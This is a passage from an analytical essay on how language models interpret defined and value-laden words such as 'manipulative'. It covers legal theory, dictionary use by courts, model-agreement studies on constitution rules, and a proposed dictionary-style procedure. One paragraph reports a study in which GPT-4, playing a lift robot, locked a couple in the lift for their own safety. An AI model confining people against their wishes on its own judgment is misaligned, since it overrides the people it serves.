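The low figures for hate speech have a different cause. The researchers drew 600 comments at random from a public dataset, and no model included more than 3.3% of them under any definition. Two sets of labels that both exclude almost every comment can't differ much, however different the definitions are. Gemma included about two comments with one definition and about 17 with another, which is a large difference for a website moderator. Low definition sensitivity would be better evidence of agreement if more of the sampled comments fell under at least one definition.

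The protest and assassination texts have the opposite bias, because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases. The table therefore doesn't show that researchers' definitions of hate speech differ less than their definitions of protest.

### When models ignore the codebook

A high definition sensitivity shows that the definition affected the labels, but the model may still have applied it wrongly. This can be checked with two definitions of assassination that differ only in whether the victim must die. Any text that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, so a perfectly consistent model would include it under both. The three models did so for between 90.4% and 95.5% of these texts.

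Misunderstanding the definitions doesn't seem to be the main problem. Before the experiment, all three models correctly answered at least 94% of the questions about what the definitions required.

Mamaev and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies that give reason for doubt. In one, a different team led by He found that models labelled texts more accurately with a detailed codebook (macro-F1 of 0.633) than with category names alone (0.457). But when the team shuffled the names so that each definition appeared under another category's name, every method scored below 0.20 on a similar measure. In the other, Halterman and Keith stripped a codebook down to its definitions and found that accuracy improved when they removed the definitions too.

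These findings are compatible with the large effects in the table, because models seem to follow a definition that adjusts a familiar meaning much better than one that contradicts it. The competing definitions of protest all describe something people already call a protest, whereas a shuffled codebook might put the definition of a protest under the name "assassination". This explanation is tentative because the experiments used different models and tasks. If it is right, a developer who defines "harm" as only physical injury should check whether the model still counts humiliation as harm, and might do better to write "physical injury" in the rule.

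### Passing a concept on in words

A model that follows a definition faithfully can still apply only as much of the concept as the definition conveys. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a concept one model can pass to another in words. They begin with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of why nobody can describe the aroma of coffee.

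In their reconstruction test, a "sender" model receives a prompt describing a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labels some texts yes or no. A "receiver" model then tries to reconstruct the prompt from the texts and labels alone. The sender labels new texts using the reconstructed prompt, and the researchers compare these labels with the ones from the original prompt.

They score the match with mutual information, which measures how much one set of labels reveals about the other. If $m$ is a text's label under the original prompt and $m'$ its label under the reconstruction, then

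$$I(m;m') = \sum_{m,\,m'} p(m,m')\,\log_2 \frac{p(m,m')}{p(m)\,p(m')}$$

The score is zero when the two sets of labels are unrelated. For yes-or-no labels, the maximum is one bit, which occurs when the original labels are evenly split and the reconstruction reproduces all of them.

Spangher and colleagues applied the test to 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, creative writing, peer review and news. They used 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, and searched for the best wording of each prompt so that a poor description wouldn't make a concept look harder than it was. They compared recovery across models of different capability. For comparison, they included simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. The concepts fell into three groups.

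| Result | Concepts | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery reached the level of the simple rules | 321 | Local patterns, such as a joke's setup and punchline |
| Recovery was still rising with capability | 884 | Patterns across a whole text, such as the consistency of a story's invented world |
| Recovery levelled off below the simple rules | 65 | Identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes |

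Concepts about identity and social groups were more common among the 65 plateaued concepts than in the other groups of concepts, but they made up only 23% of the 65, or about 15 concepts. Some concepts' group assignments are also uncertain. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group.

Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't remove the plateau, and neither did using GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models. Adding two positive and two negative examples to the sender's prompts for 449 concepts helped very little. Recovery rose by an average of 0.006 bits with two models and fell slightly with three smaller ones. Only four concepts improved by more than the expected noise in both of the larger models, about as many as would by chance.

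This does not prove that the 65 concepts cannot be expressed in words. The curves come from older open models, and Spangher and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of model they studied.

### Agreement among people and among models

People often agree about the concepts that models failed to pass on. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of these 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of the 37 (76%). For example, trained coders looking for parody in television scenes had an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement, and annotators judging whom a dark-humour meme was mocking scored 0.72.

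These concepts are therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently. But the comparison doesn't show that people are better than models at defining them. Two people can agree about parody because they have watched similar programmes for years, whatever instructions they were given. The human studies also used their own texts and definitions.

Models can also pass on a concept successfully when people disagree about how to apply it, which is more troubling for value words. Spangher and colleagues found human studies for 679 of the concepts that models passed on well or with increasing success, and people agreed poorly on 53% of them. One was whether writing is balanced and free from bias, for which human agreement was 0.21. Two models could pass "biased" back and forth using a simple rule, perhaps counting emotive adjectives, that most people might reject. The researchers acknowledge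 that their test rewards any rule the receiver can restate, including a wrong one. A developer who finds that several models apply a definition identically therefore still needs to compare their judgments with people's.

### Definitions of value words

None of these experiments tested "fair", "cruel" or "manipulative". Labels changed most obviously when a definition included a clause that a text clearly met or failed, such as a minimum of 50 people or the death of a victim. A definition of manipulation can contain clauses like these. It could say that inventing a deadline to hurry a customer counts as manipulation, and a model that knew the deadline was false would have little left to interpret.

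One definition of manipulation that researchers use includes the word "deliberately". A chatbot's transcript usually doesn't show whether the chatbot acted deliberately, just as a one-sentence claim doesn't show what kind of outlet published it. A model judging such transcripts for manipulation might label most of them "indeterminate" if it had that option. Without that option, its answers would have to depend on something other than the definition.

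Applying "cruel" may depend on knowledge that is harder to write down. Old friends can exchange insults that would be cruel from a stranger, and people who know the group can usually tell when a joke has gone too far. A definition can include the relationship as a factor, but it can't list everything the friends know about one another. If such judgements resemble the concepts that plateaued, a longer definition and a few examples might not help a model much, and the developer would need labels from people who know the group.

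A developer could use Tobia's made-up word, "ailac", to test how much a definition affects a model's judgments. The developer would replace "cruel" with "ailac" throughout a rule, keep the definition, and have the model judge the same conversations under both versions. If the model condemned the friends' insults only when the rule said "cruel", its verdict would depend on what it had already learned about that word, not on the definition alone.

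## Interpreting defined words in hard cases

Even a model that follows a written definition has to decide what the definition's words cover. Suppose the definition of manipulation includes inventing a deadline to hurry a customer, and a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a discount ends in ten minutes. This is true, but only because the chatbot's message started a timer, and the next customer will get ten minutes too. It isn't clear whether the shop has "invented" this deadline. The developer could define "invent", but the model would have to interpret the general words in that definition too.

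### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed this problem in 1958, using the rule "no vehicles in the park", which Tobia later borrowed for his experiments. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was answering the legal realists, who doubted that legal rules determine much. Hart replied that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as to an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. He thought the realists had focused too much on difficult appeals. One of them, Karl Llewellyn, had already conceded that litigated cases resemble ordinary disputes about as much as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" resembles normal life.

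Hart later wrote of the "open texture" of language. *H. L. A. Hart and the “open texture” of language* (Bix, 1991) traces this idea to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Open texture differs slightly from vagueness, because a word's boundary can be sharp in every case anyone has met and still be unsettled in a new one. For example, someone who banned vehicles from a park in 1958 would not have decided whether to allow delivery drones.

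Hart gave two reasons why careful drafting can't prevent this, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies them to AI. Rule-makers don't know what situations will arise, and they don't fully know what they would want in them. The developer who banned invented deadlines may never have considered whether they are wrong because they are false or because they rush people, but applying the ban to the shop's timer requires choosing between those reasons.

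Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that even Hart's clear cases depend on more than the meaning of a word. He imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. The deadline rule has similar cases. A customer who keeps putting off her tax return might ask a chatbot to give her a false deadline. If the chatbot complied, it would be inventing a deadline to hurry a customer, which fits the definition, but most people would think the rule wasn't meant for her. A developer therefore has to tell a model whether to follow a rule's words or its purpose when they conflict.

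Schauer adds that Hart needed an example with morally neutral words, because he wanted to show that judges can apply at least some law without making moral judgements. A rule against cruelty wouldn't have worked. Its clear cases, such as torturing a cat for fun, are clear because nearly everyone makes the same moral judgement about them. If people stopped agreeing, a case could move from the core to the penumbra without any change in the rule or the facts.

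### Dictionaries in the US Supreme Court

American judges have long looked up disputed words, and their record shows how well dictionaries decide hard cases. Brudney and Baum's 2013 study, *Oasis or Mirage*, examined nearly 700 Supreme Court cases in employment, criminal and business law from 1986 to 2011. The share of main opinions that used a dictionary rose from 8.0% between 1986 and 1991 to 33.7% between 2008 and 2010. In the five years before the study period, the share was 3.3%, though that figure covers all areas of law. Brudney and Baum think the most likely explanation for the rise is that critics were accusing the Court of activism, and a dictionary looks neutral.

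They conclude that the justices mainly used dictionaries to support positions they had already reached. Their evidence is indirect. The justices almost always cited only one or two dictionaries for a word. Antonin Scalia favoured *Webster's Second* and the *American Heritage Dictionary*, and Clarence Thomas favoured *Black's Law Dictionary*, but even justices with such preferences often cited other dictionaries. The justices had no consistent policy on whether to use an edition from the time of the statute or the time of the lawsuit. In a sample of the cases, majority opinions generally used fewer dictionaries than the lawyers had offered, and often defined words that the lawyers' briefs hadn't mentioned.

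People choosing convenient definitions would behave like this, but so would busy people with no particular method. The results on ideology don't suggest a deliberate strategy. Liberal and conservative justices cited dictionaries at similar rates, and citing one made their decisions neither more nor less ideological. The second result doesn't support the hope that dictionaries will restrain judges.

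In a follow-up essay, Brudney and Baum looked at how federal appeals courts had handled the same cases before they reached the Supreme Court. They found that judges at the two levels cited dictionaries at quite different rates. Because the cases were the same, the difference probably reflects the judges' habits more than any need to look words up.

The most common type of opinion started with the dictionary but relied more on other evidence, such as precedent or the purpose of the law. Brudney and Baum worry more about the opinions in which justices treated a definition as practically decisive and so avoided asking what Congress had intended. Fuller made the same complaint, and the justices occasionally argued about it openly. In a case from 2000, Scalia accused the majority of using a "fictitious" definition and proposed testing a definition by whether you could use the word that way at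 a cocktail party without getting funny looks. David Souter replied for the majority that an uncommon sense was justified when the ordinary one didn't fit the text and would frustrate a clear policy of Congress.

No dictionary could have settled that argument, because both justices knew the word's senses and disagreed about which one the law required. Brudney and Baum open their study with S. I. Hayakawa's 1939 remark that a dictionary's writer is "a historian, not a lawgiver". A developer who tells annotators to use a word's dictionary meaning should at least name the dictionary and the sense, or each annotator can choose as freely as the justices did.

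### Language models as evidence of ordinary meaning

Some judges now put similar questions to chatbots. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe *Snell*, an insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court put that question to ChatGPT. In an animal cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's appeals court asked a chatbot whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day.

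Supporters argue that a language model reflects how most people use words, and so should be more accurate than a judge relying on a dictionary or intuition. They also expect it to be cheaper and more consistent, and to give judges less freedom to pick the definition they prefer. Critics reply that the answers are unreliable. For example, the trampoline question produced an unqualified yes with some prompts and the opposite with others. A judge who can reword the question until the answer suits has the same freedom as one who can choose among dictionaries.

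Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that asking a model for *the* ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is only one. This objection would still apply if developers made models more consistent, as they may well do. "Landscaping" can mean making land look attractive or maintaining its plants, among other things. A judge would normally compare such readings and give public reasons for choosing one, which a higher court could reject. A model that confidently answers yes when asked whether some work is landscaping provides neither the comparison nor the reasons. Its answer would also hide an even split among speakers, like the one Tobia found over canoes.

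The objection is weaker against Deahl's question. How an hour in a hot car affects a dog is mostly a matter of fact, and a model can be right or wrong about it, but whether the owner was cruel is a further question.

### Open words in specifications

The documents that developers write for models contain many words like "landscaping", and others that are harder to interpret. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, in which one model grades another's answers. The rubric lists specific faults, including expressing personal political opinions, covering an issue asymmetrically and invalidating the user's viewpoint. But it also relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", "valid justification" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions would apply differently.

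Caputo recounts that Anthropic's researchers tested how brief a specification could be by training a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model was better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human feedback, although more specific principles gave the researchers more control over particular kinds of behaviour. The researchers also saw a "potentially huge problem" with the general principle, because it left the AI system to decide what "good for humanity" meant.

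In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to play a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple apparently unaware of a lockdown for a deadly virus wanted to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift for their own safety. When later told that time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them in might now do more harm. The law didn't specify whether confinement is a harm, or how to weigh it against a risk of infection, so the model supplied both answers.

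### How far models disagree about a rule

He and colleagues tried to measure this freedom and then reduce it. They paraphrased 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether chatbot replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each one. For each conversation, they calculated the entropy of the verdicts:

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of models that gave verdict $y$. For yes-or-no verdicts, the entropy is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split 4-1, and 0.97 when they split 3-2.

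For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The 85% figure for "humanity's benefit" includes conversations in which only one model dissented, so it is less striking than it sounds. If each of five models independently had a 70% chance of saying yes, they would fail to be unanimous 83% of the time.

They also compared the models' ordinary verdicts, given without instructions on how to read a rule, with those they gave when told to read it narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five models' ordinary verdicts tended to match the broad reading, which is closer to Fuller's position than to Hart's. The tendency varied by rule, and for one about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, most of the models' ordinary verdicts tended to match the narrow reading.

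**Instructions on how to interpret.** Courts use canons, general rules for reading legal texts. He and colleagues adapted some of them into twelve instructions and gave them to the models one at a time. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with "humanity's benefit". The comparison somewhat favours the instructions, because He and colleagues chose these five rules for the high disagreement they produced without any. Hart had predicted this kind of mixed result, writing that canons can reduce uncertainty but can't eliminate it, since they are general rules that also need interpreting.

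**Rewriting the rules.** In a separate experiment, one model stood in for twelve interpreters by judging conversations under each of the twelve instructions. A smaller model rewrote five rules to make the verdicts agree. He and colleagues then measured the average entropy on 5,000 conversations they had not used for the rewriting.

| Subject of the rule | Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
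|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery, cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation, property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
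| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are very large reductions, and most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the rewriting left value words such as "cruelty" unchanged and undefined, so the models might still disagree about whether a joke is cruel. It did change the verb, which probably changed the verdict on conversations that had nothing to do with the rule. A reply containing a soup recipe doesn't "discourage and oppose" torture, so a strict reader might say it breaks the original rule, but everybody can agree that it doesn't promote torture. Few people discuss torture with a chatbot, so clearing up this one confusion could account for most of the improvement.

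Changing the verb also changes what the rule requires. A chatbot that doesn't object when a user defends slavery may satisfy the new rule but not the old one. He and his colleagues acknowledge that this rule's meaning shifted, although their discussion swaps the original and revised wordings. They also accept that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's writer intended.

### Scoring the ambiguity of a policy

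Disagreement among model verdicts is a useful warning only if people would disagree about the same cases. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this with a score called DELTA. They gave raters a policy and a set of cases, and asked whether the policy permits each case and, separately, whether it prohibits it.

They ask both because the answers don't always mirror each other. If a school says that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself, a rater may say that the policy neither permits nor prohibits this. A rater's judgement is 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 when the two answers don't settle it. If $\bar{x}$ is the average judgement, the disagreement about a case is

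$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

The value of $d$ is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when the average answer is one half. A policy's DELTA score is the average of $d$ over all the cases. Dong and colleagues can also divide $d$ into the part due to raters who couldn't decide and the part due to raters who decided differently, but this doesn't show why the raters differed.

For the human test, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to a version of the legal test for incitement. They took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. A language model then judged the same policies and cases in the roles of various invented stakeholders.

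The simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean they put the policies in the same order. This is moderate agreement, based on 20 policies on one subject. The simulated scores still matched the human scores much better than a model's direct ratings of how ambiguous each policy was. A measure of how concrete each policy's words were had almost no relationship with the human scores. A drafter could therefore use simulated raters to find cases worth showing to people, but not as a replacement for them.

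A traditional defence of ambiguity is that people who could never agree on a precise rule may agree on a vague one. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous statements didn't reliably win more support across opposing groups. In British discussion groups, such statements drew fewer "strongly agree" responses and more lukewarm ones, while opposition hardly changed. These findings are correlations, and the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters that nobody had checked against people on those subjects. Still, the findings don't support a developer keeping "fair" undefined in the hope of pleasing everyone.

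The measured ambiguity of even a well-drafted rule depends on the cases and on who reads them. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues in which different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues concluded that principles can only be evaluated together with their interpreters.

### Ambiguity collapse

Disagreement among five models at least shows that a rule is open to interpretation, but most users consult one model and get one answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model applies only one reading of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people usually work out such meanings. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is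 a borderline case under that rule, but a yes or no from the model would not show the librarian that it was borderline, or which reading of "sex acts" had produced the answer.

People also settle on one reading without saying so, as the annotators who judged "manipulative" replies did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are worse because one model's tendencies affect a vast number of decisions, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no procedure for appealing. These concerns are plausible, though the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often the harm occurs. The same concerns lead them to object to refining rules until models agree, since users would then have even less reason to suspect that another reading was possible.

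One suggested remedy is for the model to present several readings and let the user choose. This would suit a librarian or a judge who has asked a question, but it doesn't help a shop's chatbot decide whether to mention the ten-minute timer, because the chatbot has to either mention it or not.

Dave Willner, who works on content moderation, offers another remedy. His system checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the results differ, it sends the case to the people who wrote the policy, because the text may need clarifying. Some of those cases would be false alarms, since rewording a definition changes some of a model's labels even when the rule stays the same. But a person would see the difficult cases, and the system wouldn't need a panel of different models.

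### Deciding by precedent

When a hard case reaches a person, that person's decision can guide later cases. In courts, for example, a judge records the facts, the outcome and the reasons, and later judges must normally decide similar cases the same way.

Researchers at the University of Washington have adapted the idea for AI in what they call case repositories. Caputo describes their procedure, which started with existing case studies and requests for legal advice from Reddit. For one request, about legal strategy for a mobile game company, the researchers drafted five possible replies, ranging from a refusal to specific advice. They asked legal experts which reply was best and what would change their minds. The experts mentioned facts such as the user's location and whether many of the company's customers were children. A language model then produced variations on each case by changing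 one such fact at a time, and members of the public judged which replies suited the new cases. A related proposal, case law grounding, would use precedents to guide both human and AI decisions.

A dictionary's quotations also explain a word by example, but an editor chooses them because they are typical, whereas a precedent is most useful when the case was hard. A quotation shows that a writer called something cruel, and the editor doesn't have to agree. A precedent is a ruling with reasons, and it can record that a particular joke was *not* cruel, which quotations rarely do. Editors value quotations from independent writers, but each precedent influences the next, so a bad early ruling can spread. For this reason, some judges decide no more than the case in front of them requires.

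Suppose a developer has ruled that a chatbot was manipulating a customer when it made up a deadline, but not when it mentioned the real end of a summer sale. The ten-minute timer resembles the summer sale because the price really will rise, and it resembles the made-up deadline because it exists only to rush people. The outcomes of the two rulings don't show which resemblance matters. The first ruling would cover the timer if its stated reason was that the deadline served no purpose except pressure, but not if the reason was that the chatbot had lied.

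### The analogy with jurisprudence

Caputo argues that alignment researchers are rediscovering problems that legal theorists have studied for generations. Both want to control how a powerful decision-maker, such as a judge or a model, will apply words to situations nobody has foreseen. Caputo draws especially on Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein. Dworkin thought that a judge should choose the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows the law in its best moral light. Sunstein put more weight on comparing cases, and pointed out that people can agree on an outcome while disagreeing about the reasons for it, which he called an incompletely theorized agreement.

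Written principles for models resemble Dworkin's approach, and case repositories resemble Sunstein's. Caputo wants to combine the two. Members of the public would choose a principle such as fairness, a model would generate borderline examples, and people would say whether each one was really fair and why. When people who started from different principles reached the same verdict, the model could treat that verdict as a fixed point. Caputo would also add higher-order principles for resolving conflicts, including protection for minorities, because a public vote on principles would otherwise let the majority win.

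This would give value words much more content than a bare list of principles, but parts of the argument are weak. Any two cases are similar in countless ways, as Sunstein accepted, so something has to determine which similarities count. Caputo criticises the Washington researchers for letting experts choose the relevant similarities, and hopes that a model could find them by exploring many variations of a case and the public's responses. That might work for "fair" if people's verdicts followed a pattern, but when Caputo first wrote the paper, in 2024, nobody had tried it or even trained a model on a case repository. The experiment in which adding four examples to a prompt barely helped models pass on a concept is a reason for caution, although a repository would contain many more cases, with reasons attached.

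The higher-order principles have the same problem Hart found with canons, which is that they need interpretation themselves. In Dworkin's example, majority opinion should usually prevail, but not when "serious constitutional rights" are at stake, so a judge has to interpret "serious" before applying the principle. Dworkin admitted that judges rely partly on "feel or instinct".

Sunstein's kind of agreement, on an outcome but not the reasons for it, is also rarest for contested words. Two people may agree that a chatbot should treat children differently from adults without agreeing why. But the family and the hospital in the case of the missed tumour disagree about the outcome itself, so asking them would not produce a fixed point.

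A court would decide such a case anyway, and its authority doesn't depend on persuading both sides. The losing side can appeal, and as Caputo notes, Congress can pass a new law if it thinks the courts have taken a statute in the wrong direction. A developer who adopts precedents without similar checks would have no agreed way to overturn a bad decision.

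## A dictionary-style procedure for one value word

Dictionary editors correct a bad decision by revising the entry when the evidence changes. A developer could treat a value word the same way, with an entry that records the evidence, the disputes and the developer's own decisions. The procedure below is a hypothetical example for the word "manipulative". Editors and researchers have used most of the steps separately, but no developer appears to have used them together.

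1. Collect several hundred dated uses of the word by unconnected writers, including people complaining about chatbots.
2. Sort the uses into senses, and keep two senses apart only if the model should sometimes act differently under them.
3. Define each sense, and add examples that clearly fit, clearly don't fit, or are borderline.
4. Have annotators judge each chatbot reply and state which sense they applied.
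5. Record any disagreement that remains among annotators who applied the same sense.
6. Choose the sense or senses that the model's rule will use, and publish the choice with its reasons.
7. Date the entry, and revise it when new uses or hard cases reveal a problem.

### Drafting the entry

The Britannica Dictionary, written for learners of English, gives *manipulative* a single sense, which is using or controlling people "in a clever and often unfair or selfish way". The word "often" makes selfishness optional, so the definition can cover both a guilt trip for someone's own good and a selfish sales pitch. That is enough for a learner, but a developer who may want to permit one and forbid the other needs two senses.

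Researchers and philosophers suggest further candidates. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical paper, mentions accounts of manipulation as trickery, as hidden influence, as subverting someone's autonomy and as bypassing their rationality. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. These are theories of manipulation, not reports of how people use the word, but the developer can use them to decide what to look for in the citations.

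Suppose a recipe chatbot secretly aims to make its users eat less meat, and offers them only accurate arguments. It doesn't bypass their reasoning or profit at their expense. If many unconnected writers call hiding an aim in this way manipulative, the entry should have a third sense to cover it. The draft below has only two, to match the earlier example of the five raters.

> **manipulative**, adjective. Usually disapproving. Entry of December 2026.
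>
> 1. Influencing someone by means that bypass their reasoning, whoever benefits. *Fits:* making a user doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the chatbot's. *Borderline:* repeating a true warning every day. *Doesn't fit:* showing a smoker accurate figures on lung cancer.
>
> 2. Influencing someone for the speaker's benefit in a way that leaves the listener worse off. *Fits:* persuading a user to keep paying for a subscription she never uses. *Borderline:* listing the shop's own brand first. *Doesn't fit:* recommending a cheaper product that suits the customer better.
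>
> Usage note: Some people use the word only in sense 1 and others only in sense 2. They disagree about pressure meant to help the person under it, and about sales talk that is accurate but incomplete.

The first two examples adapt gaslighting and nagging, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes among tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. Annotators could supply more borderline cases. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes a workflow in which crowd workers search the internet for ambiguous examples, the person who commissioned the labels decides how to label them, and those decisions go into the guidelines before labelling starts. Workers could also infer the right answer for closely related cases, so the list needn't be complete.

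A fuller entry would also distinguish manipulation from related words. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* separates it from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are arranged.

### Related proposals

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001) described how to get from a loose idea to a definition. They called the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term its background concept, and one specific formulation a systematised concept. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI systems often go straight from the background concept to the annotation guidelines, skipping the systematised concept.

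Their main example is measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups and a definition, then lists patterns of language that someone could count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The evaluator only then decides who will count them and writes their instructions. Keeping the definition separate from the counting lets people with no technical training object to it. For example, disabled people might point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational".

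Wallach and colleagues contrast this with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so crowd workers had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

Each sense in the draft entry is a first attempt at a systematised concept, and the developer would still need to add features that annotators can check. For sense 2, annotators could check whether the chatbot left out a fact that would probably have changed the customer's mind. Measurement usually proceeds with one formulation, but the entry also keeps the rejected ones so that someone can reopen the choice later.

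UCLA's *Contested Glossary* collects definitions of terms such as "antisemitism", "racism" and "dehumanization" from dictionaries, blog posts, scholarly articles, advocacy groups and laws. It sorts them by source so that readers notice who is defining the word and for what purpose. Its compilers deliberately don't choose among the definitions or combine them. They admit that the definitions are all in English and that very few definitions of an ideology come from its supporters. The glossary would be a good model for the evidence behind an entry, but not for the entry itself, because a chatbot can't follow twelve definitions at once.

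In *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, Rosenbloom (2026) proposes a compromise for defining disputed scientific terms. A definition would have an "essence", which is what everyone agrees is necessary, and a "definitional space", which maps the options still in dispute. Rosenbloom's essence for "intelligence" is adaptivity.

For "manipulative", the agreed core might be influence over what someone believes or does. The space would have dimensions for whether the influence bypasses reasoning, who benefits and whether the aim is hidden. This displays the options neatly, but all the useful content is in the space, because the core alone would cover both of the disputed chatbot replies and every honest argument. Rosenbloom also says that the consensus behind the essences has so far come from existing definitions and personal judgement, not from consulting the people who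 disagree.

### The two replies again

Suppose the five raters who disagreed about the guilt-inducing health advice and the selective sales pitch receive the draft entry. Each rater says which sense they originally had in mind, then judges both replies under each sense.

| | Sense 1: bypasses reasoning | Sense 2: benefits the speaker at the listener's cost | Original majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
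| Reply 1: guilt, for the user's good | Yes (5-0) | No (5-0) | Yes (3-2) |
| Reply 2: selected facts, to make a sale | No (5-0) | Yes (5-0) | No (2-3) |

Each reply now has two consistent verdicts, one for each sense, instead of the single verdict from the vote. The developer can see that all five raters find the sales pitch manipulative in sense 2, and that training on the original vote would have taught the model to permit it.

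The unanimous scores depend on everyone being able to apply a definition they wouldn't have chosen, and real annotators would agree less often. Some would feel that both senses fit, or that neither does, so the form should allow for those answers. The guidelines in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, are a useful model. Annotators tick "ambiguous" if more than one category applies and they can't decide between them, and mark the categories they are considering. They tick "uncertain" if they doubt their answer, and add a note.

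Forcing annotators to give a single answer can later lead a developer to choose a worse language model to replace them. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one, and that a model may pick differently for reasons unrelated to the text. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. Using the usual method, checking each model against one combined human label per comment, led to a model that performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for several reasonable answers.

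Some disagreement will remain even within a sense. Two raters using sense 1 may differ over a daily warning because one thinks repetition wears people down and the other thinks it just informs them. The developer first needs to know whether raters are unsure or confident in opposing judgments. *Judgment Sieve* measured ambiguity and disagreement separately for toxic comments. For the 10% of comments that raters found most ambiguous, showing more context reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. For the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines written after discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2%. Adding context to every comment, however, slightly increased disagreement, perhaps because it gave people more to disagree about.

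### The added labour

Majority labelling with five annotators takes five judgements per reply. Having all five judge every reply in both senses takes ten, and an entry with $k$ senses would take $5k$. The preparation adds little for a large dataset. If two people each sort 500 citations, they make 1,000 judgements, or 0.1 per reply for a dataset of 10,000 replies.

A cheaper version would ask annotators to judge each reply in whichever sense they naturally use, name that sense, and judge the other sense only if the five disagree. If half of the replies caused a split, the average would be

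$$5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$$

judgements per reply, plus five quick answers about the sense. But this would miss some replies. If annotators favour the two senses in a ratio of 60 to 40, all five will have the same sense in mind about 9% of the time, and a unanimous verdict would then say nothing about the other sense. Asking for the second judgement in those cases too would raise the average to about eight at most.

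The extra work of labelling each sense separately would make the rule easier to change later. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, used disagreements among crowd workers to sort items into related groups, and let the person who needed the labels decide afterwards which groups to include. This cost more than ordinary labelling, but that person could later move the boundary of the category without collecting new data. Similarly, a developer who decides next year that the rule should also cover sense 2 would already have the labels for it.

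### Choosing the governing sense

The table of verdicts doesn't show which sense the rule should use. A rule in sense 1 permits the sales pitch, and a rule in sense 2 permits the reply that uses guilt. A rule that covers both senses forbids both replies, though the developer might make an exception for health. Sense 2 also leaves open how much the listener has to lose for the word to apply.

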